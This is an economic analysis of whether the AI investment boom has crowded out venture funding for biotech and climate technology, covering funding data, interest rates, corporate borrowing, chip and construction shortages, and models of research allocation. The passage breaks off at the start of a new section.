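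AI investment probably explains very little of biotech's decline from 2021 to 2023, and perhaps a small part of its weakness in 2025. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because AI investment was also shrinking for most of the decline, policy and poor returns account for much of the later weakness, and biotech funding recovered when exits improved. The effect on the youngest companies and on specialist funds is much less certain. It could be substantial, but Chinese competition and the loss of government research money would have similar effects.

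### Climate technology after its peak

Climate funding kept falling in 2024, while AI and biotech funding recovered. It dropped by $9 billion worldwide, while AI funding in the United States alone rose by $45 billion. This pattern fits crowding out better than the biotech figures do. If climate funding would otherwise have held steady and AI caused the whole drop, climate companies lost at most 20 cents for each extra dollar of American AI investment.

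Most of the decline from the 2021 peak had other causes, though. Half of it came before 2024, while investment in AI was also falling. PitchBook's *VC Investment in Climate Tech* (2025) noted that some of the decline matched the overall fall in venture investment. Investors were also getting much less money back. Exits by climate companies were worth $102.9 billion in 2021, mainly because of a few very large listings of electric vehicle developers, but only $5.9 billion in 2024, the lowest in six years.

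The number of deals, by contrast, rose until 2023 and then fell by nearly a third in two years. Investors evidently made smaller investments at first and only later funded fewer companies. The fall in deals coincides with the AI boom, but some of it came in early 2025, when investors faced new tariffs and expected Congress to repeal support for clean energy. Funding reached its low of $9.4 billion in the second quarter of that year.

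Congress settled some of the uncertainty over climate policy in July 2025 by moving up the end of energy tax credits, and funding rose in each of the next three quarters. PitchBook attributed much of the recovery to clearer American policy and to European countries wanting to rely less on imported energy. AI probably helped too. Bloomberg's *Global Climate Tech Investment Up For First Time Since 2022* (2025) reported that private and public investors had put up to $56 billion into green businesses in nine months, more than in all of 2024, and credited the energy needs of data centers.

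Specialist climate funds didn't share in the recovery. According to Rozmaryn, they were on course to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, compared with more than $10 billion in 2021. Climate companies increasingly get their money from generalist investors, corporate buyers and stock market investors, who may have little interest in a young company with no large customer.

### What the 2026 surge leaves out

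Climate companies raised $29.2 billion in the first half of 2026, 52% more than PitchBook had recorded a year earlier. Another data provider, Currence, counted $26.1 billion, up 55%, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026).

Low-carbon data centers raised 34% of Currence's total, or about $8.9 billion. Two developers, DayOne and Nscale, raised $6.5 billion of that. The rest of climate technology raised about $17.2 billion, compared with about $16.8 billion for the whole sector in the first half of 2025. Excluding data centers reduces the sector's growth from 55% to a few percent at most, unless data centers had already raised a lot in early 2025. They probably hadn't, because funding for the category that includes them grew more than ninefold.

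A data center developer may not belong in a climate investment total. Nscale builds computing capacity for AI, so its investors are funding AI even if its electricity is clean. Counting its $2 billion as climate investment makes the AI boom appear to crowd in climate funding, when the money went to the AI industry.

The rest of the sector contained large gains and large losses.

| Field | Change from first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Explanation other than AI taking money |
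|---|---|---|
| Buildings, including data centers | More than +800% | Data center construction |
| Grid technology | Best first half on record | Growing demand for electricity |
| Transportation | +52% | – |
| Monitoring and managing climate risk | +6% | More extreme weather, cheaper satellites |
| Low-carbon fuels | −56% | American subsidies ending, European policy under review |
| Carbon capture and removal | −61% | Buyers paying for future credits instead of shares |

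Low-carbon fuels and carbon removal, the fields that lost funding, have few customers among data centers. That is consistent with crowding out, but each field's decline has another possible explanation. Low-carbon fuels usually cost more than the fuels they replace, so they depend heavily on subsidies, and investors had reason to leave when the American subsidies expired. Carbon removal companies got some of their money from customers who agreed to buy credits in advance, and equity investment totals exclude that money. It could have offset some of the lost equity, but CTVC doesn't report how much.

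Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) described data from a second database, Net Zero Insights, in which equity investment in carbon removal also fell, by nearly half. Total climate tech funding in the same data, about a quarter of it debt, fell from $43.6 billion in the first half of 2025 to $41.3 billion a year later.

Food and agriculture also lost deals. AgNavigator's *Agtech VC deal count collapsed in H1 2026* reported that precision agriculture, which helps farmers save on labor and supplies, took about a third of the remaining money. Oishii, a vertical farming company, still raised $151.6 million.

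Industrial technology was an exception to the pattern of losses. Deals rose from 64 in the last quarter of 2025 to 89 in the first quarter of 2026, and Low Carbon Materials, a British maker of concrete additives, raised $1.5 billion. Solar and wind companies struggled even though data centers buy electricity. Potential demand from AI companies was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a field to raise money.

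Stiffler described six philanthropy-funded startups, including some working on energy storage. Across the sector, seed rounds grew in size but fell to their lowest share of equity deals on record, while Series C rounds had their best half-year ever because of DayOne and Nscale. A year earlier, Series C deals had hit an all-time low of 45, according to Trellis.

The apparent fall in climate deals partly reflects late reporting. Currence counted 25% fewer deals in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and PitchBook's figures show a drop of 11%. PitchBook first counted 538 deals for the first quarter of 2026 but had raised the count to about 608 three months later. Investment totals also rise as late reports arrive. In July 2025, Stone reported in *Study* that climate investment was $13.2 billion in the first half of that year, and Currence later put the figure for the same period at $16.8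 billion.

Sources similarly disagreed about the third quarter of 2026. The headline on PitchBook's *Climate Tech* page reported a record quarter, led by technologies tied to data centers. Sustainability Online's *Climate tech funding stood at $19.6 billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a 7.6% decline from the previous quarter.

Venture capital is also a small part of the money going into clean energy. The Clean Investment Monitor (2026), which tracks spending on factories, power plants and household purchases, put American clean investment at $59 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down 22% in a year. Nearly half of the total was consumer spending on products such as electric cars. AI had little to do with that part of the decline, since the federal tax credit for electric cars had expired a year earlier.

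AI very probably explains most of the 2026 surge in climate venture funding, since data center developers alone raised almost as much as the total increase. It is far less clear how much of the losses elsewhere AI explains. Expiring subsidies account for much of the fall in funding for low-carbon fuels. AI is more likely to have crowded out investment in carbon removal and food, but the evidence is mostly that funding for them fell while AI grew. AI is at most a secondary cause of the decline from 2021 to 2024, and the case for its role is strongest in 2024.

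### AI companies as customers and investors

A large customer can help an energy company more than an investor can. The owners of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut down its last working reactor in 2019 because it couldn't compete on cost. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years, and the owners are now restarting it.

Long contracts help partly because they make borrowing easier. Suppose a geothermal plant costs $500 million to build and could earn from $20 million to $60 million a year, depending on electricity prices. A bank that worries about the bad years may lend only $150 million, so shareholders must supply the other $350 million. If a data center agrees to pay $55 million every year for 20 years, the bank may lend $400 million. The company then needs much less venture money, even if AI has made that money harder to get.

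Stock market investors have favored companies with such customers. X-energy, which develops small nuclear reactors, went public in April 2026 at a valuation of $11.9 billion. Fervo, a geothermal company, followed in May with a $1.9 billion offering and then signed a new power deal with Google. Investors have also funded nuclear and geothermal companies at earlier stages, and the five quarters to March 2026 were among the six best on record for such funding.

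In an interview described in Heatmap's *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026), Gabriel Kra of Prelude Ventures argued that AI companies were driving the largest change in electricity demand in about a century. He also thought the United States would probably have little or no economic growth without their spending. If he is right, it would be misleading to compare today's clean energy funding with what it would be if AI took no money but nothing else changed, because without AI there would also be far less demand for electricity. According to ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding*, BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need 194 gigawatts in 2035, 83% more than it forecast less than a year earlier.

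New investors have followed the customers. Dawn Lippert of Earthshot Ventures, a climate investor, said 90% of the companies it backs also have generalist technology investors. An investor quoted by McDonnell called the newcomers "a bunch of tourists", which suggests they may leave as quickly as they came. Specialist funds are shrinking, so a fall in AI spending could leave energy companies without support from either group.

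AI companies are also putting money into biotech, although on a smaller scale. *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI's 'rapid ascent'* (Fidler, 2026) describes a venture firm that invests in companies that combine technology and biotech. The firm raised a new $800 million fund soon after Anthropic bought one of its 35 companies. Such a purchase gives biotech investors cash that they or their limited partners can reinvest in other drug companies.

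Biotech companies may also be able to sell data. Luca Giani of Alumni Ventures told Davis that large AI companies want proprietary biological data. A startup that has measured how thousands of compounds affect living cells could earn money from those measurements long before it has a drug to sell.

It is too early to tell how much this will add. Dimension's fund equals 0.4% of the roughly $200 billion that life sciences venture firms manage. Isomorphic's round was much larger, but its investors may have wanted an AI company rather than a biotech one, and some of the money will pay for computing.

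### When new money changes the work

Crowding in may also steer a field toward what AI companies need. CTVC's *Inside the frenzied heart of the $11 trillion AI buildout* (2026), written from a data center conference, reported that nearly every company founded to clean up the grid or remove carbon now seemed to be seeking data center business. It also reported that many developers in the audience had once built renewable energy projects.

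Funding totals don't show when a company shifts from its original market to serving the AI industry. Suppose a battery company raises $30 million to help homes store solar power, then spends it on backup systems for data centers because data centers pay more. The database still records $30 million for energy storage, but homeowners have lost a supplier. The company's engineers now do work for the AI industry without having changed employers, which is a version of Corden and Neary's resource-movement effect.

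Biotech investors may be steering companies in a similar way. Lazarus concluded that leading venture firms were willing to return to neglected fields such as biotech and health technology if a startup was built around AI. A chemist whose promising drug doesn't need machine learning might have trouble raising money during a boom in "AI biotech". She might also add an AI component mainly to please investors, which would make the field's science look more dependent on AI than it is.

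Steering development toward the AI industry's needs does less harm when the resulting technology is also useful to other customers, as the early computer chips bought by the Defense Department were. If data centers pay for the first dozen small reactors and builders learn from them, later reactors may be cheap enough for a steel mill to afford. A cooling system designed around AI chips is less certain to benefit other customers.

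The effect also depends on which version of a technology the AI companies choose. Amazon, a large data center operator, agreed to buy 2 million tons of carbon credits from tree planting. According to CTVC, the deal cost about $40 million, or $20 a ton. At $500 a ton, the same money would pay for only 80,000 tons of carbon captured from the air by machines, and the companies developing those machines can't yet supply that much.

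## Interest rates, borrowing and scarce physical inputs

Central banks raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, which would have reduced funding for biotech and climate startups even without an AI boom. But AI may also be raising rates, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers and other borrowers have to compete with them. If so, a study that treats every rate rise as unrelated to AI will understate crowding out.

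### Why distant payoffs lose the most

Suppose an investor expects to receive $100 in ten years. If she requires a return of 5% a year, she will pay about $61 for that promise today. If she requires 10%, she will pay about $39. In general,

value today = payoff ÷ (1 + required return)^years

The same change lowers the value of a payoff three years away by only 13%, from $86 to $75, compared with 37% for the ten-year project.

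Higher interest rates can move money from drug development to software even if nothing has changed in either field, and in funding data that shift looks just like crowding out.

*Monetary Policy and Innovation* (Ma and Zimmermann, 2023) estimates how much interest rate rises affect American innovation. Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong and investors are keen on startups, so simply comparing innovation when rates are high and low would hide the damage. The paper instead uses changes in the Federal Reserve's rate between 1969 and 2007 that economic conditions at the time don't explain, and tracks innovation over the following years.

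| Measure | Largest fall after a rise of one percentage point | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | 25% | Within three years |
| Research spending by public companies | 3% | Two to three years later |
| All investment in intellectual property, including research | 1% | Within two years |
| Patents in important technologies | 9% | Three to four years later |

The important technologies are those that companies often discussed with investors, such as cloud computing and electric vehicles. Patents in other technologies fell about half as much. The venture estimate is imprecise because the historical data are noisy.

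Discounting alone can't produce a 25% fall. The rate rises in the study were temporary, and one extra percentage point for a single year lowers the value of a ten-year payoff by less than 1%. Ma and Zimmermann think that rate rises also weaken demand for new products and make investors less willing to take risks. Large public companies patented less after a rise even though they had plenty of money, which suggests weaker demand. Venture investment in early-stage startups fell even though many of them had nothing to sell yet, which suggests that investors became more cautious. The Nasdaq index was also about 8% lower for three to four years.

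These estimates can account for most of the fall in startup funding after 2021. American startups outside AI raised 64% less in 2023 than in 2021, after inflation. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by about five percentage points in 2022 and 2023. If each point cut venture investment by 25%, five points would cut it by 76%. Even if each point had half that effect, five points would cut investment by 49%.

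That calculation goes beyond the evidence, because the study measured the effects of unexpected rate changes, and the Federal Reserve was mostly responding to inflation in those years. But European companies reacted similarly. *Beyond the short run* (2025) found that they cut innovation spending by an average of 20% after the European Central Bank raised its rate from zero to 4.5%, or about 4.4% per percentage point. That is somewhat more than Ma and Zimmermann found for research spending in America.

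Interest rates explain the weak recovery since 2023 less well. A rate rise affects venture investment for up to three years, so the last American rise, in July 2023, could have held funding back until mid-2026. But most central banks had cut rates to near-neutral levels by late 2025, according to *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements. Ma and Zimmermann found that cuts help about as much as rises hurt, so the earliest cuts should have begun to help by then.

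High interest rates also didn't stop AI investment. Ma and Zimmermann point out that electrification continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and computing through the high rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Investors who expect enormous returns will still invest when the required return rises by a few percentage points. The same increase can make a battery company with ordinary prospects not worth funding, so higher rates can sharply reduce investment in other sectors while barely affecting the booming one.

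### From cash to borrowed money

AI could have had little effect on interest rates while technology companies paid for data centers out of profits and had cash to spare. Their spending has since outgrown their profits. Capital expenditures by the hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud computing networks, rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. It gives a figure of $777 billion for 2026 and a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

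*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. They borrowed part of the difference. The measures of that borrowing in the table overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Borrowers | Type of debt | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
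| Hyperscalers | New bonds | Average year, 2020–2024 | $28 billion |
| Hyperscalers | New bonds | 2025 | About $120 billion |
| Four largest technology companies | New corporate debt | 2026, to about midyear | More than $170 billion |
| AI firms worldwide | New bonds | 2025 | $243 billion |
| AI-related firms | Private credit outstanding | 2025 | $200 billion |

The hyperscaler figures come from DWealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*, and those for the four largest companies from Goldman Sachs. The last two rows come from *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Private credit means loans from investment funds rather than banks.

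AI firms still account for a small part of all corporate borrowing. In 2025 they issued $243 billion of bonds, about 8% of the worldwide total for non-financial companies, up from about 4% in 2023. Their borrowing looks much larger next to new long-term government borrowing. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports JPMorgan's estimate for 2026.

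DWealth News also reports that Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund about a third of hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure, or roughly $260 billion. Spending from profits also affects interest rates, because companies or their shareholders could have lent that money to someone else. Bond issuance therefore understates how much of the world's savings AI is using.

### Has AI borrowing raised interest rates?

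Lenders usually charge companies a higher interest rate than they charge the US government, and the difference is called the spread. In November 2025 an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) expected that spreads could widen by as much as 0.95 percentage points if hyperscalers kept borrowing. Hyperscalers did keep borrowing, but spreads had barely widened by August 2026.

AI borrowing may raise rates for other borrowers even when spreads are low. *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) reported an argument by the market analyst Ed Yardeni that investors were buying AI companies' bonds instead of government bonds, so the government had to offer higher rates to attract buyers. The companies' rates and the government's then rise together, and the spread between them stays the same. Almost every other borrower pays more as well, because banks and bond investors use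 the government's rate as their starting point.

AI companies have kept borrowing as rates have risen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" because companies expect such high returns from AI. If AI companies don't borrow less when rates rise, other borrowers must borrow less, unless savers supply more money.

Krugman gives another reason why higher interest rates do little to slow AI investment. Much of the money goes into chips that lose their value within a few years, so interest is a small part of their annual cost. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 5% to buy chips that last four years. The chips cost $25 a year in depreciation and $5 in interest. If the rate rises to 7%, the annual cost goes from $30 to $32, an increase of about 7%. For a $100 building that lasts fifty years, depreciation is only $2 a year, so the same rate rise takes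 the annual cost from $7 to $9, an increase of about 29%. Wind farms, geothermal plants and drug factories also last much longer than chips, so higher rates raise their annual costs by a larger percentage.

Krugman (2026), in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, called AI's demand for funds the likely main cause of higher long-term rates. The rate on a standard American mortgage rose from about 6% in February 2026 to almost 7.3% by early October, climbing especially fast in September. He argued that the evidence didn't fit explanations based on fear of a government default or concern about inflation. But he also thought the Iran war had triggered the rise by changing investors' expectations of the Federal Reserve, and that investors selling bonds to repay their debts had made it worse. A week earlier, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, Krugman (2026) had expressed some doubt because analysts he respected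 disagreed with one another.

The timing is strong evidence against AI having caused most of the rise in long-term interest rates. Hyperscalers issued about four times as many bonds in 2025 as in an average earlier year, but BIS reports that financial conditions eased throughout 2025. Long-term rates rose after the war began at the end of February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. BIS attributes the rise mainly to expected inflation, tighter monetary policy and concern about government finances. Rates also rose in Britain, Germany and Japan, where companies have borrowed much less for AI, but this evidence is limited because investors move money between countries, so American borrowing can raise rates abroad.

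Changes in interest rates should depend on changes in the demand for money, so the case that AI investment affects rates is stronger when based on its growth rather than its total. The American government is borrowing about $2 trillion in 2026, far more than the hyperscalers spend. But it was already borrowing about $1.8 trillion, according to Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math*, so its borrowing grew by around $200 billion, while hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by $361 billion.

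AI probably raised long-term rates in 2026, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the increase. The war explains when the rise started, and AI borrowing may help explain why it continued.

Rising AI share prices could also raise borrowing costs, even if no AI company issued a bond. When the shares rise, their owners feel richer and spend more, and companies can raise money more easily. An economist quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that the Federal Reserve might then keep its rate higher than it otherwise would. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms' share of the American stock market rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, and that the gains have supported consumer spending.

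### AI and the neutral interest rate

AI could affect interest rates for longer than a war or a stock market rally, whose effects last months or a few years. It could do so by changing the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If that rate rises by one percentage point, the central bank has to set its own rate a point higher to keep inflation steady. Venture funds would then have to plan for higher rates over their whole ten-year lives.

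AI could raise the neutral interest rate because companies want to invest more and because people who expect to be richer save less. It could also lower the rate if it replaces workers, because people worried about their jobs may save more and a larger share of income will go to company owners, who spend less of it than workers do. BIS used an economic model to examine four possible outcomes.

| Scenario | Economic growth | Neutral interest rate |
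|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | Stays at about 2% a year | Unchanged |
| AI gives growth a limited boost | Rises by a fixed amount | Higher |
| AI improves itself and produces new ideas | Keeps accelerating | Higher |
| Displaced workers spend too little to support new investment | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its old level |

The scenarios differ in the long run, but AI does not initially lower the neutral rate in any of them. This early period matters most to a startup raising money now.

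According to Reuters, Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, found that estimates of the neutral interest rate had moved closely with workers' share of income, which has mostly fallen since the 1990s. He expects AI to help workers do their jobs rather than replace them, so the share should recover. If the link holds, the neutral rate would rise too.

Central bankers have said less about the size of the effect. In an August 2026 speech, Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh mentioned the "ever-expanding pools of capital" going into AI infrastructure. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS say only that the AI boom may change the neutral rate, which nobody can observe directly. They warn that central banks could make mistakes in either direction. Estevão, who works for the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, described the same problem in the IMF's magazine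 (*AI Can Lift Global Growth*, 2026). The Federal Reserve may keep rates too high if AI is raising productivity unnoticed, or cut them too soon if data centers cause power shortages that raise prices.

A higher neutral rate would hurt other sectors less if it came with higher productivity. A venture investor who raises her required return from 20% to 21% will pay 8% less for a company that pays off in ten years. If AI tools make that company's eventual product 10% more valuable, she'll still pay slightly more than before. But data centers need money now and most of the productivity gains have yet to arrive, so companies outside AI may pay the higher rate for years before they benefit.

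### How much investment has AI borrowing displaced?

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Is AI crowding out other investment?*, a Project Syndicate commentary from September 2026, argues that AI companies want far more capital just as savings are declining and interest rates are already high. In its account, their competition for capital raises borrowing costs and may leave companies outside AI unable to finance new factories, equipment and projects. The commentary cites forecasts that the major technology companies could spend as much as $1.4 trillion by 2027.

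The Goldman Sachs economists whose analysis Axios reported had made the best counterargument a month earlier. They estimated that AI borrowing had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and had perhaps reduced other investment by $10 billion. They put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, which implies that each dollar of it displaced less than two cents of other investment through this channel. This is a much stronger argument than pointing to low spreads because it estimates how much investment was lost.

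The 0.05-point estimate may still be too low. If it measures only the spread, it leaves out the rise in government rates that worries Yardeni. It also came before the surge in rates that September.

The disagreement is largely about how much AI has raised interest rates, so the table compares several possible increases. Goldman's figures imply that each percentage-point increase reduces investment by about $200 billion. The table applies that ratio to other companies' investment and uses Ma and Zimmermann's estimate for venture capital. The last two rows assume that AI caused a quarter or half of the 1.3-point rise in mortgage rates, and that other companies' borrowing costs rose by as much.

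| Rise in rates due to AI | Other business investment lost | Venture investment lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $10 billion | 1% |
| 0.33 points | $65 billion | 9% |
| 0.65 points | $130 billion | 17% |

In the last row, other companies would lose a substantial amount, about 22 cents for each dollar of AI investment. If AI caused a quarter of the rise, they would lose about 11 cents.

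The table's venture column almost certainly overstates the damage, and the actual effect on venture funding could be a small fraction of the figures shown. In Ma and Zimmermann's data, much of the harm came from falling share prices and weaker demand. When AI investment pushes rates up, share prices and demand are usually rising. Biotech companies then have to meet a higher required return, but they can also list their shares in a strong market, as 13 did in the first half of 2026.

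Other lenders have also continued to lend. Global Finance's *AI* cites an estimate that AI companies' 2026 capital expenditure would equal about half of the previous year's American investment-grade bond market, which serves borrowers with good credit. It nevertheless describes credit markets as resilient. American companies of all kinds issued about $1.7 trillion of these bonds from January to July 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, so AI companies' borrowing hasn't shut other companies out of that market.

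That doesn't show how companies with weaker credit are affected. A profitable food manufacturer can pay an extra half a percentage point in interest, but a hydrogen company building its first plant has no profits to pay it from. A bank may also refuse to lend to the hydrogen company if it can lend to a data center with a signed tenant instead. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reported that lenders were asking for higher returns even from the technology giants, which had borrowed around $500 billion since 2024.

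### Other investment in the national accounts

If AI is displacing a great deal of investment, the displacement should be visible in the national accounts, the official statistics behind GDP. Because the accounts have no category for AI, Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* tracks the change since late 2022 in investment in software, information equipment, and power and communication structures. This measure includes much that isn't AI, such as ordinary payroll software.

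Estevão reports that American investment in information equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates lagged, and he called this pattern a two-speed expansion.

Krugman finds that technology investment has risen as a share of GDP since the beginning of 2023, while the share of all other business investment has fallen. He considers this clear evidence of crowding out and contrasts it with the technology boom of the 1990s, when other investment rose along with technology investment. He attributes most of the difference to foreign money, which poured into the United States in the 1990s but isn't doing so now. The federal government was also running budget surpluses by the end of that decade, so it wasn't competing for savings.

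Yardeni observes that foreigners have been buying more American corporate bonds than government bonds. This doesn't contradict Krugman, because a foreign investor who buys a hyperscaler's bond instead of a government bond brings no extra money into the country, and someone else still has to lend to the government.

Krugman's comparison is better than one based on shares of total investment, because during an AI boom arithmetic alone would lower another sector's share of GDP little, if at all. But as in venture funding, a sector's share can fall while its dollar investment grows. The starting date also matters, because American factory construction reached a record in 2024, helped by subsidies for chip and battery plants, and would probably have declined afterward anyway.

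Tariffs, tight monetary policy and weak demand could also have held back investment outside technology. They should have left different traces.

| Cause | Long-term interest rates | Cost of builders and equipment | Investment hit hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI taking money and materials | Higher | Higher | Long-lived buildings and plants |
| Tariffs | Unclear | Higher for imported equipment | Manufacturers that import parts |
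| Tight monetary policy | Higher | Lower | Housing and young companies |
| Weak demand | Lower | Lower | Industries that follow the economy |

Weak demand fits worst. Long-term rates have risen, unemployment is fairly low, and builders are busy. Krugman stresses that crowding out requires such conditions.

Tariffs explain weak investment in other sectors better than competition with AI companies for loans does. The BIS puts the average American tariff at 10% in the second half of 2025. It estimates that the most affected American companies absorbed about two-thirds of their higher costs through lower profits, which left them less money to invest. A manufacturer that postponed a new factory in 2025 may have done so because steel parts cost more and it couldn't predict the next year's tariff, even if no AI company had outbid it for a loan.

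The effects of AI and tight monetary policy are the hardest to tell apart, because AI may be one reason rates are high. Construction costs are the strongest sign that AI has a separate effect. High rates alone should leave builders short of work, but contractors have been moving to data centers.

International comparisons are more encouraging. Aldasoro and colleagues divided countries by an index of how prepared they are to use AI. They found that business investment has grown faster in the better-prepared countries since late 2023, and that total investment is also higher there. They conclude that business investment hasn't grown at the expense of housing or public investment.

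That finding doesn't answer Krugman. Data centers and drug factories both count as business investment, so it can't show whether AI investment displaced other kinds. The better-prepared countries also differ from the rest in wealth and industry. And if American AI borrowing raises interest rates worldwide, investment could fall in both groups, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the loss.

AI investment has probably reduced some other business investment in the United States, though the national accounts can't show how much. The largest losses seem to be in housing, offices and factories rather than in venture-backed technology startups.

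### Chips, power and builders

AI can also delay other companies' projects without making money scarcer. A memory chip factory might make 100 chips a day, and a new factory takes years to build. If data centers buy 30 more chips a day, everyone else gets 30 fewer, even if they have plenty of money. The displacement rate, measured in chips, is 1 until a new factory opens.

The AI boom has made some computer hardware more expensive for other industries. Aldasoro and colleagues report that American export prices for goods with a high AI content rose markedly over two years, while prices of other goods fell or stayed broadly flat. AI firms increased their investment much faster than chipmakers did, so demand exceeded capacity. Krugman writes that the resulting jump in memory prices has hurt carmakers and makers of personal computers. A startup that builds farm robots would also pay more for memory.

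The war could also have contributed to the chip shortage by disrupting the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to clean and cool their equipment. Many Asian countries get most of their helium from Qatar, whose exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz. But some of the largest Asian technology companies told investors they had enough in stock to avoid immediate trouble. Chip prices had also been climbing before the strait closed, so AI demand better explains most of the increase.

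The clearest evidence of displaced projects comes from construction. Axios reports that contractors' gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on other projects, and that this has drawn labor and equipment away from other building work. A contractor that could build a biotech laboratory for $92 million and charge $100 million would earn a margin of 8%. If a data center offered 17%, the laboratory's owner would have to pay about $111 million to get the same crew, or wait.

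Electricity is scarce only in certain places. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites International Energy Agency projections that data centers will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The increase is less than 2% of the electricity the world now generates. But data centers cluster near one another, so power can be scarce around them while a factory 200 kilometers away might have no trouble getting it. Estevão warns that power bottlenecks could cause local overheating while other parts of the economy remain weak.

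Grid connections and large transformers often go to whoever ordered first, at a price that barely changes. A battery factory in line behind three data centers may open two years late. Such a delay can bankrupt a startup with only 18 months of cash, but it doesn't show up in interest rates or venture funding totals.

Some long waits for equipment have causes other than AI. BIS reports that makers of gas turbines for liquefied natural gas plants had order backlogs of three to five years even before the Iran war. Power stations also use gas turbines, so data centers with their own gas-fired power supply add to demand for equipment that the gas industry was already waiting for.

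Spending on AI services can also displace other technology spending within a company. Goldman's economists noted that firms facing large new AI bills may cut back on other software. A software startup could then lose customers even while its investors remain willing to fund it, and the lost sales would make its next funding round harder to raise.

Shortages eventually encourage new supply. Aldasoro and colleagues note that the AI boom has revived investment in electricity generation, and high memory prices give chipmakers a reason to expand. If those power plants and factories open as AI spending levels off, other industries may get cheaper electricity and chips than they would have had without the boom, though too late for a startup that needs them in 2027.

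## Whether the mix of technologies suffers

When the AI boom takes money, engineers or electrical transformers from another field, society loses only if they would have done more good there. Investors' choices are a reasonable guide to where resources do the most good when investors' returns reflect all of a project's benefits and costs, but those returns often leave some out. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that society's return on innovation is about twice the innovator's own.

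The gap matters most when it differs between fields. Suppose $100 million spent on an AI sales tool would return $150 million to investors and bring everyone else $20 million of benefits. The same sum spent on a vaccine would return $120 million to investors and bring $600 million of benefits to people it protects from illness. Investors would choose the sales tool, and society, including the investors, would get $170 million instead of $720 million.

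Not every AI dollar displaces a dollar of something else, however. If a dollar of AI investment creates *v* dollars of social benefit, a dollar invested elsewhere creates *w*, and *d* is the displacement rate, then

change in social benefit per extra AI dollar = *v* − *dw*

If other American startups would have matched their 2019 pace without the boom, the estimated displacement rate is 0.07, and the displaced projects would have to be more than 14 times as valuable as the AI projects for the boom to do harm. At 0.35, close to the ceiling, they would have to be nearly three times as valuable. The typical biotech or climate startup probably doesn't meet the higher standard, but a vaccine that prevents a pandemic might. If some AI investment makes disasters more likely, *v* could be negative, and the boom would then do harm even at a displacement rate of zero.

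### Too many teams on one problem

Popular fields can attract too many researchers even when inventors capture the full social value of their work. Suppose two research teams can each choose to work on an AI product worth $200 million or a pathogen sensor worth $120 million. A team working alone on either project has a 50% chance of success. If both teams work independently on the same project, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and each is equally likely to finish first.

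The total expected value is $160 million if the teams work on different problems and $150 million if both work on the AI product. Yet both choose AI, because a team that joins its rival there can expect half of the $150 million, or $75 million, compared with $60 million from the sensor. Joining adds only $50 million of expected value, and the other $25 million comes out of the rival's expected winnings.

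Hopenhayn and Squintani extend this reasoning to many researchers and problems. If a problem is worth *z*, and *m* researchers have a probability *P*(*m*) of solving it, competitors move between problems until every one they work on offers the same average payoff:

*z* × *P*(*m*) ÷ *m*

Society does best when an additional researcher would contribute the same amount, *z* × *P*′(*m*), on every problem. In standard models of patent races, the average payoff exceeds that contribution by the largest proportion on the problems with the most researchers, so too many researchers work on the most profitable problems. These aren't necessarily the most important ones, since easy problems also offer high expected returns.

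Other losses build up over time. When one team wins, its rivals have to start again on something else, and no team considers that loss to others when it joins a race. Competitors also rush to solve the most valuable problems. A planner could leave some of these for later to avoid crowding, since a problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year.

The size of the loss depends a lot on the assumptions. In one rough calculation, where researchers can't switch to other problems, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one. In another, where they can switch at a cost, the competitive allocation achieves only 28% of the possible value. The second estimate seems too pessimistic for AI, because a laboratory that loses a race can usually keep its customers and reuse much of its software.

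The supply of researchers is also fixed in the theory, so a team that joins one field must leave another. This is more realistic early in a boom than later, when more people have trained and funding has grown. The theory also requires either that a second team on a problem adds less than the first (crowding) or that switching problems takes time or resources. Otherwise, it would be best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem and then move to the next, as competitors would do anyway. Finally, inventors in the theory capture the same share of social value in every field. If AI companies capture an unusually small share, AI may have no more researchers than it should.

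Stronger patents wouldn't prevent crowding, because they reward whoever solves a research problem, and crowding occurs because nobody owns the problem itself. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, add that firms may race toward easy but less valuable inventions, or choose difficult ones because they can keep more of the value. Ordinary patents and prizes can't correct this because they don't take account of the inventions nobody pursued.

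### When a head start lasts

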